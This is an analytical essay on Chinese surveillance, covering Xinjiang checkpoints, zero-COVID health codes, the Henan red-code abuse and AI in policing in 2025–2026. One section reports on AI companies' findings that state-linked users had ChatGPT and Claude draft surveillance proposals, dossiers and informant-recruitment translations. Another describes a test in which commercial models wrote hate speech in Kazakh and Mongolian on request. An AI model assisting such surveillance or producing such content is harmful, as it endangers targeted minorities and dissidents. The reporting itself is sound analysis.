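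Machines may well now do much of the observing and identifying that officers did at checkpoints, but there is less evidence that this is why the checkpoints were removed. The Associated Press reporter saw fewer cameras in 2021, although some of the remaining ones may have been better or harder to notice. Petrov found that the face scanners at parks and markets had disappeared along with the guards. If the authorities had wanted machines to take over, they could have kept the scanners and removed only the guards. A journalist who sees a camera also can't tell whether software analyzes the footage or whether anyone acts on the results.

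Fear and imprisonment better explain when the checkpoints began to disappear. Xinjiang's courts sentenced 30,595 people in 2016 and 99,326 in 2017, according to OHCHR. The number who received more than five years, life imprisonment or death rose from 8,136 to 86,655. By the time the checkpoints began to go, many of the people police considered dangerous were in prison, and everyone else knew what could happen to them. An elderly Han shopkeeper told the Associated Press that the Uyghurs "don't dare do anything around here anymore." Stopping people several times a day adds little control over a population this frightened, and it annoys everyone, which had worried Urumqi's police as early as 2017.

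This would also explain why so many of the remaining controls are personal. Someone has to approve a trip abroad, find a guarantor and question the traveler afterward. Software could handle the forms, but travelers come back because of the threat to their families.

Petrov thinks tourism also mattered, because checks at every step made it hard to present Xinjiang as a prosperous region. Xinjiang reported 302 million tourist visits in 2024 and about $50.4 billion in tourism revenue, more than five times its domestic security budget in 2017. The government had subsidized some of the travel with coupons. But tourism had already set records in 2017, when the checkpoints were at their worst for Uyghurs. Petrov says Han tourists also had to go through the tiring checks, while witnesses told Amnesty International that Han people could usually avoid them. Tourism can explain why the authorities rebuilt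 Urumqi's bazaar and removed razor wire from public buildings, but not why they thought it was safe to do so.

Saving money is a weaker explanation, since Xinjiang's security spending does not seem to have fallen back to its level before the campaign. Foreign criticism probably gave officials another reason to make the system less visible. Petrov also mentions Chen Quanguo's replacement by Ma Xingrui, a technocrat from Guangdong. That may have sped up the change, but the Associated Press had reported it months before Ma took over in December 2021.

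Mass imprisonment and the fear it created probably did the most to make the checkpoints unnecessary. Cameras and phone tracking may have made the police more confident about removing them, and tourism gave them a reason to start with the places visitors would see. If so, the removal of the checkpoints may show only that a state can reduce street checks after it has locked up a large part of the population, and it is not good evidence that machines can replace police.

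Better data could settle which explanation is right. Police staffing records would show whether officers left the force or moved from the streets to prisons, villages and control rooms. Logs from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform would show how many investigations began with a camera and how many with an informant or a home visit. Satellite images could date the removal of the larger roadside checkpoints in each county. If cameras replaced the checkpoints, they should have disappeared first where police had installed the most new equipment. If they were removed for the sake of tourism, they should have gone first along the tourist routes and stayed longest in remote villages. If residents' fear made them unnecessary, they should have gone first where the authorities had detained the largest share of people.

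Ten-year prison sentences from 2017 begin to run out in 2027, and tens of thousands of people could come home over the following years. Their return will be another test of whether the police can now control the region with cameras, without putting officers back on the streets.

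## Zero-COVID as a nationwide trial of close control

From 2020 to 2022, under the zero-COVID policy of ending every outbreak by testing, tracking and confinement, the rest of China also had checks at doors, records of people's movements and local officials who could order people to stay home. No other policy since the Mao era has applied controls on movement of comparable reach to nearly the whole country. In early 2020 the authorities confined at least 760 million people to their homes, according to *Comparative analysis of China's Health Code*. *Pandemic State-Building* (An and Zhang, 2024), a study of the laws and local offices behind the policy, describes how the government, at the policy's height, could locate almost any city resident to within a few blocks and quickly decide whether to quarantine them.

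### The health code

The health code was a colored barcode on a person's phone that determined where they could go. The payment app Alipay and the messaging app WeChat launched the first versions in February 2020. *COVID-19 and Health Code* (Liang, 2020) reports that 900 million people in more than 300 cities had one by that August.

To get a code, users entered their name, national ID number and any symptoms. The software added data on where their phone had been, how long it had stayed in risky areas, and whether they had been near someone who might be infected. Local governments supplied case numbers and could change the rules. People with a green code could move freely. A yellow code usually meant a week at home, and a red one meant two weeks of quarantine, at home or in a central facility. Yellow meant seven days in Hangzhou but 14 in Shandong, and the authorities did not publish exactly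 how they assigned the colors, according to *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19*.

People scanned a barcode at the entrance to a subway station, shop, office or housing compound and showed the result to a guard or volunteer, who let in those with green codes. Each scan also recorded the visit, which helped officials trace contacts. Someone whose code turned red could not take a bus or go to work. To get back to green, they had to finish quarantine and usually test negative. The South China Morning Post's *The colour-coded Covid app that's become part of life in China* explains that appeals had to go through neighborhood staff.

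Like Xinjiang's police platform, the code relied on ID numbers and fairly simple rules, and it could lose track of people in similar ways. *Living in the era of codes* (Yu, 2022) retells a story that circulated on WeChat about a flight to Lhasa that had to land in Chengdu, then a high-risk city. The captain told passengers to keep their phones off so that there would be no record of the stop, and their codes stayed green. The story may be embellished, but the weakness it describes is real. The code also excluded people without smartphones, some of whom were turned away by bus drivers. In late 2020 the government ordered public services to accept other proof, such as ID cards, but about a year later one of Yu's interviewees saw a driver refuse an old man who could not show a code.

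The health code was not very accurate, but it was cheap enough to be useful. In *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic*, Xiao (2021) compared 322 cities that introduced it at different times and estimated that it detected only 53 percent of infections, yet saved about 200,000 lives and 0.5 percent of China's output in 2020. He also modeled an app that warned only its user. If 40 percent of the people it warned stayed home, the economic benefit would have been 65 percent smaller. By this estimate, most of the code's economic benefit depended on people enforcing its results at entrances. These figures come from a model of the epidemic's first year and may not hold for later variants.

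The codes never became a single national system. Cities and even districts built their own, and people complained of "one person, six codes." Local governments were reluctant to share their data because the data gave them power, according to Thornton (2023), a political scientist at Oxford. The technology was also unreliable. AFP's *Not easy being green* (2022) describes a city where mass testing overwhelmed the system. It crashed again during a strict lockdown, and the city fired the official in charge.

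### The people behind the code

In February 2020, nearly 4 million community workers were on duty in 650,000 urban and rural communities, according to *Nearly 4 million community workers fighting on front line of epidemic control* (National Health Commission, 2020). Each worker was responsible for about 350 residents. Urumqi's grids had one staff member for every 41 residents, counting police and volunteers.

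These workers had much more power than before the pandemic. Neighborhood organizations had mostly provided services, and as late as 2019 Beijing was still wary of giving them enforcement powers. On January 29, 2020, it ordered them to trace contacts and register visitors. By 2022 they were phoning people who had bought fever medicine. If a resident had been to the same grocery store as an infected person, staff could put a "pop-up" on their health code that restricted travel until they had passed more tests. They could also put a camera outside someone's door, seal a building, or call the police if a resident refused to comply.

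In summer 2021, well before Shanghai's long lockdown, researchers carried out 37 interviews in eight of the city's housing estates. They found that local staff were already exhausted after 18 months of zero-COVID work, according to the University of Exeter's *Chinese Communist Party zero-covid "volunteers" have suffered from stress and anxiety*.

### Shanghai, spring 2022

Yang (2023) recounts that Shanghai's officials and experts tried to control an Omicron outbreak without a full lockdown because of the city's importance to the economy, but the national leadership imposed one. The lockdown began east of the Huangpu River on March 28 and west of it on April 1. Most restrictions lasted until the end of May.

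The health code could show who had recently been near an infected person, but with infections all over Shanghai, officials had to test everyone. They tested 9.1 million people in the eastern half of the city within two days (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce, *Lockdown key for Shanghai*, 2022). They then tested all of the city's nearly 26 million people more than once. If one medic can swab 600 people a day, testing everyone in one day takes about 43,000 medics. This helps explain why 15 other provinces and regions sent more than 38,000 medical staff (Xinhua, *China sends nearly 40,000 medics to Shanghai in tough fight against Omicron*, 2022). The army sent another 2,000 (Michigan Public, 2022).

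Confining people to their homes took even more labor, because someone had to guard the gates and bring food. *Party members step up to front line of outbreak* (Cao, 2022) reports that more than 720,000 party members, officials and others had registered to help by the end of April. That is one for every 36 residents, a higher ratio than in Urumqi's grids. However, many of them may have done little, and the effort lasted only a few months.

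Even so, there were not enough people to keep the city supplied. A neighborhood committee secretary who was trying to order food for her residents told a reporter that her heart was racing and she couldn't go on, according to Radio Free Asia's *Shanghai extends lockdown as armed police patrol gates of residential communities* (2022). Many residents got food only by organizing bulk orders with their neighbors. The health commission had ruled that medical and delivery workers with permits could travel normally, but Sixth Tone reported that health workers with passes had trouble leaving their compounds, and that many who got out could not return. Some market vendors lived in their vans.

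### What it cost

Provincial governments spent at least 352 billion yuan ($51.6 billion) on containment in 2022, according to Reuters' *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022* (2023). The true total was higher, because only about 20 of the 31 provincial-level governments had published figures. The reported amount was about a quarter of what China spent on domestic security that year, and more than the 312 billion yuan that local governments earned from land sales after costs.

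Guangdong, the richest province, spent 71.1 billion yuan on COVID control in 2022 and 146.8 billion over three years, according to CNN (2023). The 2022 figure was about 560 yuan per resident. Beijing spent almost 30 billion yuan, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China 2022 budget deficit widens to record 8.96 trillion yuan*, or nearly 1,400 yuan per resident. That is more than Xinjiang added to its domestic security spending in 2017, the year the camps filled, when the increase was about 1,160 yuan per resident.

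Not all of this money paid for control. South China Morning Post's *How zero-Covid was a costly lesson for China's local governments* notes that Guangdong's total included vaccinations, subsidies for companies and aid to other provinces, and that the budget reports do not give a full breakdown. But the totals leave out volunteers' unpaid time and the income people lost while locked in.

China may well have lost more in output than it spent on containment. Xiao estimated that the early lockdowns reduced China's output by 1.1 percent in 2020, which would be roughly 1.1 trillion yuan. There is no comparable estimate for 2022, but Shanghai, which produced about 4.3 trillion yuan in 2021, gives an idea of the scale. If the lockdown cost the city a quarter of two months' output, it lost about 180 billion yuan, half of what the reporting provinces said they spent on containment in 2022.

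### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 customers of four rural banks in Henan province found they could not withdraw their money. Some protested outside the banking regulator in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in late May. When others set out to join them in June, their health codes turned red. Several told Luo (2022) that their codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station.

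The city's Communist Party discipline inspectors confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them when they scanned barcodes at particular sites, according to Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Two senior members of the city's pandemic command had made the decision. They were Feng Xianbin, deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the police and courts, and Zhang Linlin, head of the city's Youth League. Three others carried it out. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) reports that one of the five punished was an executive at a big data company. Feng lost his post, and the others received lesser punishments.

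Very few officials had to act to stop more than a thousand depositors. Turning the depositors back in person would have required officers at stations across several provinces. Officials in Zhengzhou only had to match a list of names to ID numbers, because guards posted to control COVID were already checking everyone's health code. Officials could do the same to any group they could list.

But the abuse was easy to spot, because healthy people who had not been near an outbreak could see that their codes were wrong and compare experiences online. Even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could undermine support for the fight against the virus. This may be why the authorities punished the officials so quickly. But in July more depositors found that their codes had turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health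 Code* (2022), and many said the codes went green as soon as they called the city's hotline. Thousands still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

### The Urumqi fire and the protests

On November 24, 2022, a fire in an Urumqi apartment block killed ten people by the official count, and dozens according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project. Parts of the city had been under lockdown for more than 100 days. Hong Kong Free Press' *Deadly Xinjiang fire stirs anger at China's zero-Covid policy* (2022) reports that people online said parked cars, left without power during the lockdown, had kept fire engines from reaching the building. Officials denied that barricades had trapped anyone inside. The head of the city's fire department said that some residents' "ability to rescue themselves was too weak," and police arrested a woman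 for spreading false information about the death toll, as PBS's *China loosens some restrictions in Xinjiang after COVID-19 lockdown protests* reports.

Walsh and Chen (2022) interviewed the victims' relatives and found that the crackdown in Xinjiang had already split up these Uyghur families. Few of the people who mourned the victims across China seem to have known this. In Urumqi, most of the protesters visible in videos were Han. A Uyghur woman said that Han people knew they could speak against the lockdown, while Uyghurs who did so would go to prison or the camps (Radio Free Asia, *Deadly fire in Xinjiang prompts protests across China over strict COVID lockdowns*, 2022).

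Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and other cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper. Some demanded political change as well as an end to lockdowns. The state had more detailed records of people's movements than ever before, but it did not prevent these crowds from forming.

The zero-COVID system was better at finding people after the protests. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Must End Reprisals against Protestors, Investigate Urumqi Fire, Free Detainees* (2022) describes systematic police reprisals within days. An and Zhang argue that the government put down the unrest with the capacities it had built for zero-COVID, but they do not establish how much of this was done by electronic tracing and how much by neighborhood staff and police. One of those arrested was Yashar Shohret, a young Uyghur who had joined a vigil in Chengdu for the victims of the Urumqi fire.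 Police held him for 21 days and detained him again the following August, according to Li's *Yashar Shohret* (2023).

### Why the policy ended

The government abandoned most of the controls in December 2022, only days after the protests. The protests are the obvious explanation, and Walsh and Chen write that they helped tip the decision. CUNY reports that on January 8, 2023, the state news agency gave different reasons, saying that the virus had become difficult to eliminate and that the social and financial costs of prevention were growing. An official account would be unlikely to credit protesters whatever their influence, but the reasons it gave are plausible.

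A more infectious variant leaves more work for people to do. Suppose that each infected person would pass the original virus to three others, and that the health code detected 53 percent of cases before they infected anyone. The average would fall to 1.4, and masks, testing and other measures would have to prevent only 29 percent of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. If each person would infect ten others, which is plausible for Omicron, the average would still be 4.7, and the other measures would have to prevent 79 percent of the remaining infections, which in practice meant locking down whole cities.

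Omicron and the cost of containing it were therefore largely a single cause of the policy's end. Shanghai eventually controlled its outbreak, so containment was possible in one place, but local governments could not afford to repeat that effort in city after city. The policy would probably have ended within months even without the fire. The protests better explain why it ended so abruptly. Records of the leadership's discussions could show whether it had already set an end date, but none are public.

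### How far the comparison with Xinjiang holds

Under zero-COVID, as in Xinjiang, software made it easy to sort people, but checking and confining them took enormous numbers of staff. Local officials also had similar reasons to be too strict. They could lose their jobs over an outbreak, just as officials in Xinjiang could get into trouble for missing a suspect, and they faced few consequences for restricting someone unnecessarily.

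But the task was much easier under zero-COVID than in Xinjiang, because a laboratory test could show whether someone was infected, while no test could settle whether a Uyghur was loyal. Quarantine usually ended after a week or two, but a camp detainee could wait a year for a decision on release. For most of the three years, most people outside locked-down areas had green codes and could go about their lives. The authorities detained many people who broke the rules, but they did not intern a large share of the population.

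People also had reasons to cooperate, at least at first. They feared the virus, and the controls seemed to work. In a survey of nearly 6,000 people in 2020, more than 90 percent expressed high confidence in the health code. Surveys in China may overstate support for the government, but the rush of volunteers suggests that much of it was real. That support did not extend to every use of the code. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou tried adding a score for "civilized" behavior, such as obeying traffic rules and volunteering, but ended the trial after three days of public anger.

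Most people under zero-COVID were Han, and officials treated them with more restraint than they had shown in Xinjiang. They could not easily frighten a billion people the way they had frightened 13 million Turkic Muslims, and they relied on other Han to guard the gates. They gave up the policy after support faded, less than three years after it began. Its end does not prove that harsher methods would have failed, because officials never tried mass internment outside Xinjiang.

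Chinese authorities kept some of the system they had built for zero-COVID. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi publicly deleted a billion pieces of health code data, but few other places did the same. Guangdong introduced a new code that links residents' ID numbers and addresses, and that they can use to enter libraries and hospitals. In 2024 the party and the cabinet called for a professional force of community workers within five years, with secure pay and better training, according to South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid*. One of the force's purposes is to "maintain social stability."

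## AI in Chinese policing in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the eastern city of Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain" was using DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. A city brain is a control center that pools camera feeds, emergency calls and other records from across a city. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read, summarize and write. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureaus said the models would help them assess risks, dispatch officers and analyze data.

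According to the study, police and their suppliers both have reason to exaggerate because they want to look advanced and in step with national policy. There is plenty of evidence about what Chinese police have bought, less about what they use, and very little about what works.

### What the police buy

The broadest survey of surveillance purchases, ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, dates from 2020 and covers about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. Only one of the contracts awarded in 2009 mentioned faces, compared with about 470 in 2019. In 2019, at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment. Contracts that mentioned "Sharp Eyes," a national campaign to cover key public places with cameras, were worth 14 billion yuan over about five years. That is 10 yuan per person in China and less than a quarter of what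 Xinjiang spent on domestic security in 2017 alone, though it excludes other surveillance projects.

Face recognition was still unusual in many places. Chongxin, a county in the northwestern province of Gansu, ordered nearly 400 cameras in 2019 but listed only five as suitable for face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. ChinaFile called the national system an unfinished patchwork, though its researchers could not check on the ground how well any of it worked. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* adds that no single database held all the country's surveillance data. Much of the technology was the same as in Xinjiang. The main difference was that Xinjiang's police watched whole ethnic groups, while police elsewhere concentrated on people they already considered a risk.

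C4ADS, a research group in Washington, has since examined newer records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, found that the main buyers were police bureaus, which were acquiring biometric equipment that uses AI. They bought mostly from Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecom companies. Much of the hardware came from Hikvision and Uniview, two camera makers under US sanctions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, list some of the phrases Kondi searched for, including one about identifying "Non-Han Persons" with a separate alarm. They also report that Hong Kong's police paid a subsidiary of the French company Thales more than $10 million for palm print and fingerprint systems.

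The study covers 346,298 records, but few of them concern surveillance. Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that C4ADS flagged contracts containing at least two of 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data." It flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, fewer than one in 300 of the region's records. Police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of these, or 15 percent, though they may still have been the largest single group of buyers. The three largest suppliers together had only 31 of the 368 contracts.

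The records behind these numbers begin in September 2020, when most of the system already existed, so they can't be used to measure how Xinjiang's purchases changed after the camps. C4ADS also cautions that the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts.

In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi, a county in central Xinjiang, signed a contract for a "smart campus" costing 796,900 yuan, or about $113,000. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026) describes its 15 face-recognition terminals, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify one in under 0.2 seconds. When a student misses curfew, the system sends staff an alert with a photograph and the student's details. The computers use gaming graphics cards that US export controls don't cover. A teacher with a list could have done the same curfew check at the dormitory door, and staff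 still have to find the missing student.

*Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal, 2026) concludes from procurement records that surveillance in Tibet and neighboring areas has become highly integrated. That could well be true, because Chen Quanguo's police posts and grids had been in place in Tibet for over a decade. But a contract to connect two databases is better evidence that they were separate when the police signed it than that they are connected now.

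### What language models add

Face recognition only identifies whose face a camera has seen. By the time language models arrived, police also had software that collected everything known about a person in one place. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2022) examined 50 procurement documents for surveillance software, much of it a type called "one person, one file." The contracts cost between a few million and nearly 200 million yuan. The earliest mention of this type that Ohlberg had seen was in a 2016 plan from Shawan, a county in Xinjiang.

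A file like this can contain thousands of sightings, purchases and phone records, and an officer has to read it to learn anything from it. A language model can summarize it in a page and answer questions about it. Prisons in Fujian province say they are using DeepSeek to predict how prisoners will behave by combining their messages, family backgrounds and risk reports.

Language models can also read messages in bulk. A keyword filter misses jokes and allusions, and it flags people who used a banned word innocently. A language model can take the rest of the conversation into account. The companies that censor China's internet still use people, however. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job adverts for censors and found that AI did much of the scanning and deleting, while people supplied the political and cultural judgment.

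Video is harder to search than text. Older software could find only what its makers had trained it to recognize, such as a license plate or a red car. Newer models learn from pictures paired with descriptions, so an officer can type "man in a gray coat pushing a child's bicycle" and get the closest matches. This could matter a great deal in a city like Urumqi, which had far more cameras than its staff could watch. The officer still has to check whether any of the matches is the right man.

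Language models can also write reports, which Chinese policing produces in enormous numbers. A model could turn brief notes into the kind of assessments that home visitors in Xinjiang had to write, or invent them for an official who had never made the visit.

Prosecutors and courts use AI in a similar way. Shanghai has used the 206 System since 2019 to check evidence and advise on whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics who had access to it found that it weighed more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what it recommended but not how it worked. iFlytek, which makes the system and supplied Xinjiang's voice collection equipment, had its own language model in 89 courts and other judicial bodies by October 2024. Chinese courts already convict nearly every defendant, so AI can hardly raise the conviction rate, but it can speed up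 cases.

Police descriptions of these systems include few results. Weiyuan, another county in Gansu, says its DeepSeek platform can analyze the movements of suspects and the features of vehicles. Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, ordered a platform from Baidu to detect illegal parking, street vendors and crowds, and to raise an alarm when people gathered. The order does not specify which gatherings should trigger the alarm. Ryan and colleagues think city brains are still at an early stage in using language models. The clearest success they cite comes from Hangzhou in 2020, when a system using ordinary face recognition identified a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The story appeared in the police ministry's own newspaper.

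### What American companies have caught

Some of the best evidence on how officials use language models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude. Neither offers its service in China, but some people there use them anyway, and the companies can see their requests.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model." The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when certain Uyghurs were on their way. ChatGPT helped only with the proposal, and the tool would mainly need to match lists, as the IJOP did in 2017. Another user wanted plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan Facebook, YouTube and other foreign sites for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could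 not tell whether anyone had built either tool, and thought individuals were using ChatGPT for their work rather than whole institutions adopting it. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that the Chinese authorities had long watched their population and now hoped AI would make them a little better at it.

A year later, the use looked more organized. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, exiled Tibetans and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The users wanted a dossier on each person that included anything the state could use as leverage.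 A state security bureau also had Claude write an internal manual on using AI for surveillance.

If one analyst can finish a dossier in a working day, 3,000 a month would take about 140 analysts. AI could plausibly save that much labor, because the work is all reading and writing. But Anthropic could see only what the users typed, not what happened in their office, so it is hard to know how many people AI had replaced, or whether anyone read thousands of dossiers a month.

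Another user, possibly a contractor for Chinese state security, was trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. He spoke no Arabic. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into Chinese records, translated replies as they came in and checked that his messages sounded right in the local dialect. It refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. He looked especially for people who still had family in Xinjiang. A language model can find such people from abroad, but threats against their relatives work only if police in Xinjiang can go to the relatives' homes.

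Most of the people in these cases live abroad, where China has no street police, but some of the work was closer to domestic policing. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Chinese officials used Claude to rate social media posts for political sensitivity and pick out people for "control," which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, writes in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

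Both companies chose which cases to publish and benefit from seeming alert to misuse. OpenAI also presents its findings as part of an argument for "democratic AI." But the details are specific, and the two companies describe the same kind of office work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper without much changing whom governments target. He also said that after Anthropic blocked them, some users had moved to open models, which anyone can download. A ban by either company would have little effect on police bureaus that already run DeepSeek.

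### The Ethnic Unity Law

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress took effect on July 1, 2026. According to the news site Domino Theory, it makes Mandarin the main language of teaching from preschool through high school and encourages marriages between Han and other ethnic groups. It also requires parents to teach their children to love the Communist Party. Amnesty International says the law requires conformity instead of protecting diversity.

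The law also gives officials a great deal to monitor. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) review the articles likely to involve AI. Article 31, which mentions AI by name, creates a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity. Article 52 tells local governments to complete their warning and reporting systems for ethnic affairs. They argue that only AI could realistically provide enough labor to enforce a law this broad.

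This is probably right for what people post online, but much of the law concerns what happens at home. A language model can't analyze what a mother tells her son over dinner unless a device records them. In Xinjiang, officials had to stay in people's homes to find out such things. The new law also makes families, schools and religious institutions responsible for enforcing it, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *China's 'Ethnic Unity' Law is Already Harming Uyghurs*. The article describes videos of workers taking down Uyghur street signs while officials look on, and says residents cannot safely show even sadness. A camera might record their faces, but someone has to decide to treat sadness as resistance.

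The law could also create more unrest for the police to handle. When Inner Mongolia expanded teaching in Mandarin in 2020, parents and students protested and staged boycotts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The party then purged ethnic Mongolian officials whom it thought insufficiently committed.

### Reading Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian

Minority languages are hard to monitor automatically. Language models learn from text, and far less text exists in Uyghur or Tibetan than in Chinese. Companies have little reason to make up for this, because China has only about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians, and not all of them use their group's language. In late 2025 Ryan and colleagues reported that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handled these languages too poorly to monitor them effectively.

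The state is therefore paying for minority-language models itself. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to build models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory plans a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyze text, pictures and video, track how opinions spread and warn officials early. The laboratory also wants to cover speakers of these languages in neighboring countries. In June 2025 Lhasa's government announced a project to develop Tibetan models. That September, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto Chinese-made servers.

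These statements describe what the state wants and don't show how well the models work. Lopez and Ottinger's November 2026 essay reports an outside test in which Lopez asked commercial models to write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, and they did. The essay concludes that the law demands more than AI can do to police these languages, and that the state's progress is not reaching the models people use.

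But the test measures what a model refuses to write, not what it can understand. A model that writes hate speech in Kazakh on request must have learned a fair amount of Kazakh. Its makers have not trained it to refuse in that language. That is a problem for a company that must block such content, but not for a police officer who wants to know what a Kazakh message says.

The evidence on how well AI handles Uyghur is mixed. A government service platform that opened in 2025 in Khorgos, on the border with Kazakhstan, uses DeepSeek and can reportedly answer questions in Uyghur. But explaining how to get a permit is much easier than noticing sarcasm in a voice message full of slang, which software has to transcribe, translate and then judge as suspicious or not. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. Because nearly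 all the messages will be innocent, most of those flagged could be false alarms, which is the base-rate problem.

The gap will probably narrow, because models improve quickly and Uyghur is closely related to Uzbek, which has many more speakers and more text to learn from. The Ethnic Unity Law also pushes children toward Mandarin, which the police's software already handles well. If the law works as intended, the next generation will be easier to monitor even if the Uyghur models never get much better.

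### Cameras that claim to read feelings

At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the camera maker Tiandy showed a device for the rooms where suspects wait for interrogation. It measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once when they stand in front of it for about ten seconds, according to *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026). Abnormal readings appear in yellow or red next to the person's face. Companies at the fair said such equipment could help make up for a shortage of frontline officers. Some also claimed to assess suspects' mental state, risk level and motives.

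A camera can measure a pulse because skin changes color very slightly with each heartbeat. Tiandy says its results are more than 90 percent accurate. Even if that is true, the figure applies to vital signs, and a fast pulse has many causes, including an innocent person's fear of being questioned by the police. The camera may be more useful for warning of a medical emergency and for catching officers who break the rules, such as by leaving a detainee alone. The IJOP's app is also used to monitor police as well as suspects.

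Software that reads emotions from faces has a weaker basis. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou has used face recognition at roll call to flag prisoners who seem angry, so that a psychologist can step in. Barrett, Adolphs, Marsella and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl more when they are angry, but only about 30 percent of the time, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. How people show an emotion also varies with culture and situation.

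Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 prisoners at a roll call are angry, that 6 of those 20 scowl, and that 5 percent of the other 980 scowl for some other reason. A camera that recognized every scowl would flag 6 angry prisoners and 49 who were not angry, and it would miss the other 14 angry prisoners. A better camera could not fix these errors, because they come from assuming that a scowl means anger. Inferring what someone intends to do would be even harder, since most angry people never attack anyone.

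The danger is that officers will trust the machine's output anyway, as they had to with the IJOP's flags. A red box around a suspect's face could influence an interrogation even if it means nothing. The technology could also make people hide their feelings more carefully, as Uyghur families learned to do when officials came to stay.

### Robots and drones

A video with Zhang's article shows humanoid traffic police robots on the streets of Hangzhou. Directing traffic is a much simpler task than pulling a driver out of a car. A robot at a checkpoint could scan ID cards, but Xinjiang's fixed gates already did that without replacing the officers beside them.

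Police use far more drones than humanoid robots. By 2024 the special patrol police in Jiujiang, a city in southeastern China, had more than 560 drones, which they said covered 4,200 square kilometers, or one drone for every 7.5 square kilometers. A drone can reach a crowd before officers do and follow someone who runs away, but it does not do the jobs that needed the most staff in Xinjiang, which were searching pockets, taking people from their homes and guarding them afterward.

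### Whether AI reduces protest

The best evidence that police AI changes what people do comes from before language models arrived. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues combined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020. They found that local authorities bought more face-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

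Measuring whether the technology then reduced protest was harder, because places with more unrest often buy more of it, and a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it causes protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which governments don't control and which affects unrest because people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to a smaller rise in unrest in prefectures that had bought a lot of face recognition than it did elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the technology had suppressed protest.

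The method is clever but has limits. Areas that bought face recognition may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, for example by hiring more police. The researchers tested for some such differences but could not rule out all of them. They also relied on news reports to count unrest, so if local governments that bought cameras became better at keeping protests out of the media, the count would fall even if the number of protests did not. Protests that depend on the weather are probably small ones over wages or land, so the result may not apply to people angry enough to protest in bad weather.

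The protesters of November 2022 were angry enough to go out despite the cameras. But Ryan and colleagues report that police later found and visited even some people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them not to protest again. Police probably identified them through cameras and phone records, but officers still had to go to their homes.

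## What it would take to cover all of China

The division of the four tasks of control between machines and people has been similar in every case so far. The table shows whether machines or people did most of each task.

| Case | Observing | Sorting | Checking | Coercing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2017 | Mixed: phone, card and electricity records, plus home visitors and neighbors | Mixed: IJOP flags, plus village meetings | Mostly human | Mostly human |
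| Xinjiang since 2021 | Probably mostly machine in cities | Unclear | Mixed: cameras and phone tracking, plus officials who approve travel | Mostly human |
| Zero-COVID, 2020–2022 | Mixed: phone locations, plus medics with swabs | Mostly machine | Mixed: a phone scan in front of a guard | Mostly human |
| Rest of China, 2025–2026 | Mixed: cameras and phone data, plus informants | Mixed | Mostly human | Mostly human |

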